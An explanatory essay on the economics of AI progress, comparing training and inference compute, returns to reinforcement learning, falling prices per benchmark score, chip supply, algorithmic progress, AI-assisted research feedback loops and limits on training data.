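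Extra training takes less total compute than extra inference if the model will give more than 100 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day reaches that point in 100 days. A mathematical proof is needed only once, so extra inference takes far less compute than extra training.

The calculation assumes that the two improvements are equal. At Jones's rate, matching ten times the training takes 15 times the inference, and the break-even point falls to about 64 billion answers. The calculation also assumes that every question needs the longer answer. If only one in a hundred does, the service can give 10 trillion answers before training becomes cheaper. The developer also has to pay for training in advance, and a newer model may replace this one before the investment pays off. Training ten times longer helps only if the developer has enough useful data. On some tasks, neither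 kind of compute can replace the other.

### Dividing the gains of reasoning models

Reasoning models use more RL and give longer answers, but only the longer answers require more compute each time the model is used. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute the two together are worth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of one developer's ordinary models as a function of training compute. They then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, and divided that by the training compute of the model the reasoning model was presumably built on.

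On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting performed as well as GPT-4o was estimated to perform with about nine times the training compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The extra training probably used less than 20% as much compute as the original training.

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Switching from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking contributed about as much as then turning on extended thinking. If the two steps together multiply effective compute by ten, each multiplies it by about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many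 tokens as 3.5, so some of the gain they credited to training may have come from longer answers.

Ord tried to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using the same data and the same pair of models. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score at the older model's length. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score was the gain from RL. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

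| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have started from a better base model than the older model, in which case, Ord notes, the share due to RL would be even smaller. A straight line also fits badly near 0% or 100%, though Ord found that an S-shaped curve led to the same conclusion. The larger weakness is that the evidence comes from one pair of models and three benchmarks with answers that are easy to check.

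Dividing the credit between RL and longer answers is also a problem in itself, because most of the gain probably required both. Before RL, a model gains little from writing 30 times as much, because it has not learned to use the extra length. DeepSeek's results from voting with GPT-4o also suggest this. Without RL, most of the 28 points gained on MATH would probably have been out of reach, and RL would have added only 6 points without the longer answers. Ord accepts that RL made the longer answers useful. The division correctly identifies which gains require extra compute at every use, but it does not explain well what caused them.

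### What further RL is worth

Ord then estimated how much scaling up RL itself would help. In OpenAI's o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 showed a similar slope.

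To convert this into pretraining compute, Ord assumed that a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL. Ord cites Jones for the conversion, but at Jones's rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth about a 225-fold increase in inference, which reduces the required increase in RL to about 50,000-fold. Ord's conversion is at the high end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and the RL estimate is very sensitive to it because the calculation squares the inference multiplier, along with any error in it.

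Scaling up RL was at first an efficient way to improve models, because developers had used so little compute on it. If RL compute begins at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL and pretraining compute were already equal for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord concluded that RL would soon stop producing gains for little extra compute, which left longer answers that use more compute as the main way to turn compute into capability.

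Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL gains come largely through longer answers but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from a few points on charts with unnumbered compute axes. They also reflect one company's early methods, from a time when RL used so little compute that nobody needed to make it efficient. In one study of RL scaling, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at much smaller scales. If the same were true at o3's scale, a tenfold increase in RL compute would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's pessimistic conclusion would no longer follow.

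Models improved greatly in the year after Ord's essay, which counts against reading it as a forecast that progress would stall. But developers do not publish how much RL compute they used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the slope of performance against RL compute changed.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

A new ability that is expensive to use at first may become cheaper. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, or about 5 per year.

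*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured this more systematically. It combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate how the price of a given score changed. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looked only at open models, which many competing companies can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. With those adjustments, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

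*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a nearly identical figure of 3.22, drawn from Gundlach's work, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It also quotes an earlier study in which raw prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such high figures partly to counting the price per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Some disagreement remains even when the price of whole benchmark runs is counted. Ruiloba Portilla used this method for an index of several benchmarks and found that prices fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average was 32,000, mostly because the very expensive o1 was the starting point for one score level. Without that level, the average was 27.

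Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year in Gundlach's data. This is compatible with a fall in the cost of any given score. If this year's best score costs $100, the same score may cost $10–20 next year, while next year's best score costs $300–1,800. When the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming, perhaps because RL had improved performance more there without lengthening answers as much.

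Costs at the frontier can also rise because models are doing longer tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a gain should count as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If a model does work for $3 that a person would do for $100, and later does work for $30 that a person would do for $1,000, its cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 3% of the human cost.

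Redwood Research separately analyzed tasks from the evaluation group METR, looking at the longest ones that each model could complete about half the time. Leading models did them for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that share had not risen as the tasks grew longer. This is strong evidence against the claim that better AI must become uneconomic, at least for tasks like METR's. The evidence is weaker for open mathematical problems, which people may be unable to solve at any price.

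### Turning search into training

The break-even calculation counts only the benefit to the user who reads the answer, but distillation can also use that answer to train another model. In January 2025, the essayist Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor, which can learn from each solution with the dead ends removed.

Gwern reasoned from AlphaZero's loop of search and training, noting that the finished Go network plays at about professional level without search and at superhuman level with a little. On this view, a laboratory might use most of its computers for search and still sell a cheap model that searches very little.

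This lowers the break-even point. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has its model attempt a billion problems with 10¹⁶ operations each, for a total of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the original training run. If the next model learns to answer equally well with 10¹⁵ operations, each answer saves 9 × 10¹⁵. The savings match the compute used for the search after about 1.1 billion answers, not counting the compute needed to train on the results. Longer pretraining took 100 billion answers to break even.

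Snell and colleagues anticipated such a loop in 2024. In their comparison, search did better when a model would write few tokens relative to its pretraining data, and they expected this to be usual when a developer generates data to improve its own model. Ord (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, arguing that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether developers use it mainly to serve customers or as part of training.

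Parts of the loop already work. RL uses inference to improve a model's weights, and s1 learned long reasoning through distillation. Ruiloba Portilla points to falling inference costs and a trend towards smaller models trained on more data, both of which make reasoning data cheaper to produce. But public data cannot show how far the laboratories have taken this, or how many times search and training can be repeated before the gains stop.

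The analogy with AlphaZero is weakest where no reliable checker exists, because the next model may learn the judge's mistakes along with the correct answers. DeepSeek's failed attempt at such a loop is another reason for caution.

Distillation may also lose abilities that benchmarks don't measure. Ruiloba Portilla cites work suggesting that a model below a certain size cannot learn rare, complex tasks however much data it is trained on, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may be falling faster than the price of getting work of a given quality.

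## Compute and ideas as limits on further progress

More compute and better methods both usually improve a model, and the exchange rates between training and inference do not show whether compute or methods are limiting progress. Developers use their chips to pretrain new models, train them further with RL, run the experiments that lead to better methods, and serve users. Chips in use for one of these jobs are unavailable for the others, so growing demand for compute in one job can make it scarce in another.

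### What ten times the pretraining compute buys

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, the average penalty for poor predictions on text the model has not seen. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p. A probability of 50% costs 0.69, and one of 10% costs 2.30. The DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla rule fitted this formula to the loss in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

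L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute, C, is again about 6ND operations. Two of the six are for making a prediction, and the other four for working out how the weights should change.

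Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.70, both exponents are 0.3, and each penalty is 0.12. The loss is then 1.94. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data, which lowers each penalty to 0.085 and the loss to 1.87. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 1.82. Each step removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E, so the loss keeps falling, but each further improvement of the same size takes more compute.

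Empirical estimates of how fast loss falls with compute vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an exponent of 0.154 from the 2022 study, which means a 30% reduction in loss for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper's own experiments, with much smaller models, gave 0.093, or a 19% reduction.

A developer who spends the whole tenfold increase on a larger model, with no new data, gets a loss of 1.88 instead of 1.87. Even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.82 on the same data. By this formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but by much less without more text.

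### The loss of OpenAI's base models

Late in 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's base models over time. The losses are given as log-perplexity, or average loss per token, measured on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

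The improvement was uneven. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then a large drop starting with GPT-5.3. If so, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from RL and other post-training. That counts against any claim that bigger pretraining runs were the only way to make progress in those years.

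OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a little to automated research. It does not separate the effects of the long-term research and the compute, and outsiders cannot do so from the scores because nobody knows E for this code. At the 2022 exponent, moving from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 19 times the compute if E were 0.50, and about 270 times if E were 0.65. Larger computers over three years could easily explain a 19-fold increase, but a 270-fold increase would probably need better methods too.

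The graph may also mislead. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two laboratories can therefore compare models directly, but this comparison does not test the trend over time.

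Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

### Returns to RL compute

RL has a ceiling, because no model can solve more than 100% of its problems, and in practice the ceiling may be much lower. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure it, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They described each run with an S-shaped curve, which in slightly changed notation is

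R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)ˢ)

R is the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed after training with compute C. R₀ is that share at the start of training, M is the ceiling on R, H is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30%, M is 60% and s is 1. The model then reaches 45% when C equals H, 57% when C is ten times H, and only 59.7% when C is a hundred times H.

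The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000.

Better methods could raise the ceiling. Using more precise numbers to calculate the model's output probabilities reduced small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. In one comparison, this change raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems and longer chains of thought also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. When the researchers removed single components from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling hardly changed, so no one component was essential once the others were in place.

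A larger base model helped far more. Meta's Llama-4 Scout had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. RL compute therefore yields more for a developer that has also invested in pretraining. Each ceiling applies to one model trained many times on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so new problems might raise it too.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually plateaus only at a late stage of training that most researchers cannot afford to reach. Before that stage, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. Predictions from either fit were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute, but their reliability varied more in programming and planning. A laboratory planning a tenfold increase in compute therefore cannot be sure from such a fit whether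 performance will keep improving or level off.

The leading laboratories' position on this curve is unknown. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's RL as for its pretraining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute used after pretraining among the figures that developers should publish but mostly have not.

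### Chips for experiments and users

Final training runs use a small share of a laboratory's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute to train the models it released and 90% on experiments and other training that never reached a product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although figures after 2024 are scarce. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest training runs would take a growing share of that capacity, so training compute could not keep growing faster than capacity indefinitely.

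The capacity to serve users is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model writes long outputs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

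The supply of chips has not kept up. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on building new computing capacity, because new factories take years to build. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, rose by about 30% in the months after November 2025, although computer hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages. All three large makers of the fast memory that AI chips need had already sold most of their 2026 supply.

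Manufacturers are expanding fast. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* found in November that demand still exceeded supply.

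Money is a less immediate limit. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios put the largest cloud companies' investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, and judged that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But worldwide spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so compute production could not grow much faster without dramatic changes to the economy.

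Electricity and local opposition may also become limits. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity among the possible constraints on future growth, and cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

All this shows that developers want more chips than they can get, but not that chips decide who has the best model. If they did, the laboratories with the most compute should have pulled ahead. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. Yet in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's compute had been growing faster, and it may have used a larger share for research. These differences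 complicate the comparison, but Anthropic still caught up with considerably less compute, which is hard to explain if compute is the only thing that matters.

### The case that ideas are the limit

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an "age of research". He described the years from about 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could rely on more compute and data to produce better models. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. His main reason, much like Chollet's, was that models generalise far worse than people.

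Sutskever also argued that testing a good idea does not take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs.

He and others think language models lack continual learning. A new employee makes mistakes, learns how the organisation works and is much more useful after six months. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to reread its notes or start again. Good notes can help a lot, as the gains from preserved memory on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But a person cannot learn the piano by writing down advice about it, and a model that keeps notes about a skill may likewise not acquire the skill.

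Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though the models can prove famous conjectures. However, the published finding does not show that a lack of continual learning was the cause. The models may have lacked context, or failed on tasks that are hard to check.

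Other evidence from 2026 counts against the stronger version of Sutskever's claim. OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed for almost three years when he gave the interview, but it then fell steeply, so pretraining had not reached its limit. However, OpenAI credits research for part of the fall, which would also be expected if new ideas had been needed to make larger computers useful again. ARC Prize sees the remaining weakness as an "invention gap", a weakness in thinking of new ideas rather than in learning on the job.

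### How fast methods improve

If ideas matter, better methods should lower the compute needed for a given result. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the required training compute falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard estimate, about threefold a year, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. From 2012 to 2023, this compounds to a factor of 22,000.

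Later estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach | Better algorithms with data and model size held fixed | about 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including RL | about 10×, with a range of 2–50× |
| MIRI | Matching abilities that others already have, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

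The low figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and train on the leader's outputs.

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and he warns that it might change from one day to the next. Ho accepts the criticism that his 2024 paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months, but one covers pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's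 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices of open models.

Ho also found the results hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, but their designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that much of the rest came from a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale.

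### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained small transformers with recent improvements removed and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the design language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test still left the total under 100-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

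They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one.

An advantage grows this way when the new method has a better exponent. Suppose an old method needs C^1.25 units of compute to match what a new one does with C units. The new method is then 10 times as efficient at 10,000 units and 100 times as efficient at 100 million, without any further invention. Someone who measured progress by comparing each year's largest model with the old method would see steady improvement that came entirely from larger computers.

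Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected earlier advice to use larger models and less data, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total.

This weakens Sutskever's point about small experiments. Sixty-four GPUs were enough to show that the transformer worked, but most of its advantage appeared only after companies built far larger computers. A promising method might look mediocre, or even worse than existing ones, in an experiment that a small team can afford. Ideas would then depend on compute both for researchers to recognise them and for anyone to benefit from them.

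The evidence is thin, however. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. Small errors in the exponents would greatly change the totals. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for changes in the exponents in their larger collection of published models and found almost none. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does.

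Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept building larger computers. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that use it more efficiently.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Economists have a measure for this kind of question. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can take the place of another. If σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research output F, in which K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to compute:

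F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so output is also 1. Compute then stays fixed while the number of researchers grows:

| Researchers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 2, even with infinitely many researchers. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).)

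Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of chips. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes.

Their other specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers must test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This specification gives an estimate of σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without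 more experiments.

So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and the data are too limited to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year.

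Khatri and colleagues' work on RL gives some support for using small experiments, because the early part of a run often predicted the rest. Gundlach and colleagues' work supports the opposite view. Both could be right if small experiments are reliable for refining a known method but poor for finding a new one.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research change this question because they let a laboratory use compute for research labour. A laboratory with too few researchers can run more copies of a model, so it is limited partly by how many chips it has. Those copies compete with experiments and customers for the same hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

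If σ is above 1, this could produce a feedback loop in which better models find better methods, which produce better models. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth in the quality of methods, Q, as

dQ/dt = θQ^φ F^λ

where θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and λ describes how much is lost when many researchers work at once. With σ above 1 and AI systems that can fully replace human researchers, growth keeps accelerating on fixed hardware if φ + λ is greater than 1. With σ below 1, it does so only if φ alone is greater than 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

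*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour could replace human labour, but deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, took another route. They called the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive and asked instead how strong the whole loop is now. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

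- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both roughly tripled each year
- the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5

Each point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, but the actual rise is unknown. Anthropic's staff reported that its models made them four times as productive in early 2026. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, this comes to about 9% per point. The researchers concluded that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough, and they thought the fourfold figure was probably too high.

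That conclusion is fragile. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the first number becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough if the staff's fourfold figure is right, but not if the true gain is twofold, which gives about 4% per point. The calculation also assumes that better methods help as much as more compute at any scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

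AI systems might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI agents improve only one of them. Even if the agents cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows when it reaches the part that AI cannot improve. They think AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making existing software run faster, and least with new designs that need expensive experiments.

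Pachocki expects AI's help to extend to new designs soon. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and that many fundamental advances in pretraining, arriving in quick succession, are conceivable as early as 2027. He compares this to mathematics, where results came suddenly once the models were good enough, but concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments. A model can check a proof with a little more compute, but testing an idea about pretraining may require training another large model.

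## Data as a limit on further progress

Developers need text for pretraining and tasks with checkable results for reinforcement learning, and a shortage of either could limit capability. But they can train on the same text more than once, generate new text and build new tasks, so whether data limits capability depends on how well these substitutes work.

### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In their 2024 revision, they explain why this date was too early. They had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections, and that developers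 could train models on the same text several times.

The new estimate started from Google's index, assumed to hold about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens, and the median was 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty. Only 10–40% of web text was judged good enough to use, but the total was then raised because models can train on the same text more than once. This left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so developers would probably use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. They could use it up by 2025 if they trained small models, which are cheaper to run, on extremely large amounts of text.

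Published figures from 2026 rule out the earliest of these dates, at least for open models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, according to the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion in 2026, about a tenth of the estimated stock. That is only about twice Llama's total, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have more than tripled it. The leading American laboratories may use much more data.

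Slow growth could mean that developers do not need more text, or that they cannot find more worth using. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives some support to the second explanation. The team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text and put only 0.98 trillion in its top quality tier and 0.92 trillion in the next. The boundaries between tiers are somewhat arbitrary, but the grades suggest that developers could run short of good text long before they run short of text in general.

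Progress would not stop as soon as developers ran out of new text to train on. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models alone could still bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before reaching a plateau. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 1,650 trillion tokens, if models can learn as much from them as from text.

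### What repeating text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much a model gains from reading the same text again. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

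D′ = U + U r* (1 − e^(−r/r*))

Each time a model repeats the same training text, the repeat is worth less than the one before, with an estimated decay constant of about 15 repeats. With 1 trillion different tokens, four passes are worth as much as 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and 16 passes are worth as much as 10.5 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 16 trillion.

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it never counts extra passes as harmful. A model trained repeatedly on the same text eventually overfits, memorising details of that text at the expense of patterns that apply to new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which rises with each repeat and grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique text.

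Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. In a second pass, each token was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

2.7 (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. With 500 million different tokens, their fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute made the predicted loss worse, whether it went into a larger model or more passes. In that case, data was a binding constraint and compute was not.

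However, Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and other recipes make better use of extra compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to get the best model from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which discourages memorisation. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, lowered the estimated limit to 3.27 with 300 million parameters per model. They calculated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match larger models and ensembling combined. Distilling eight models into one kept 83% of the gain, so users would not have to run the whole ensemble.

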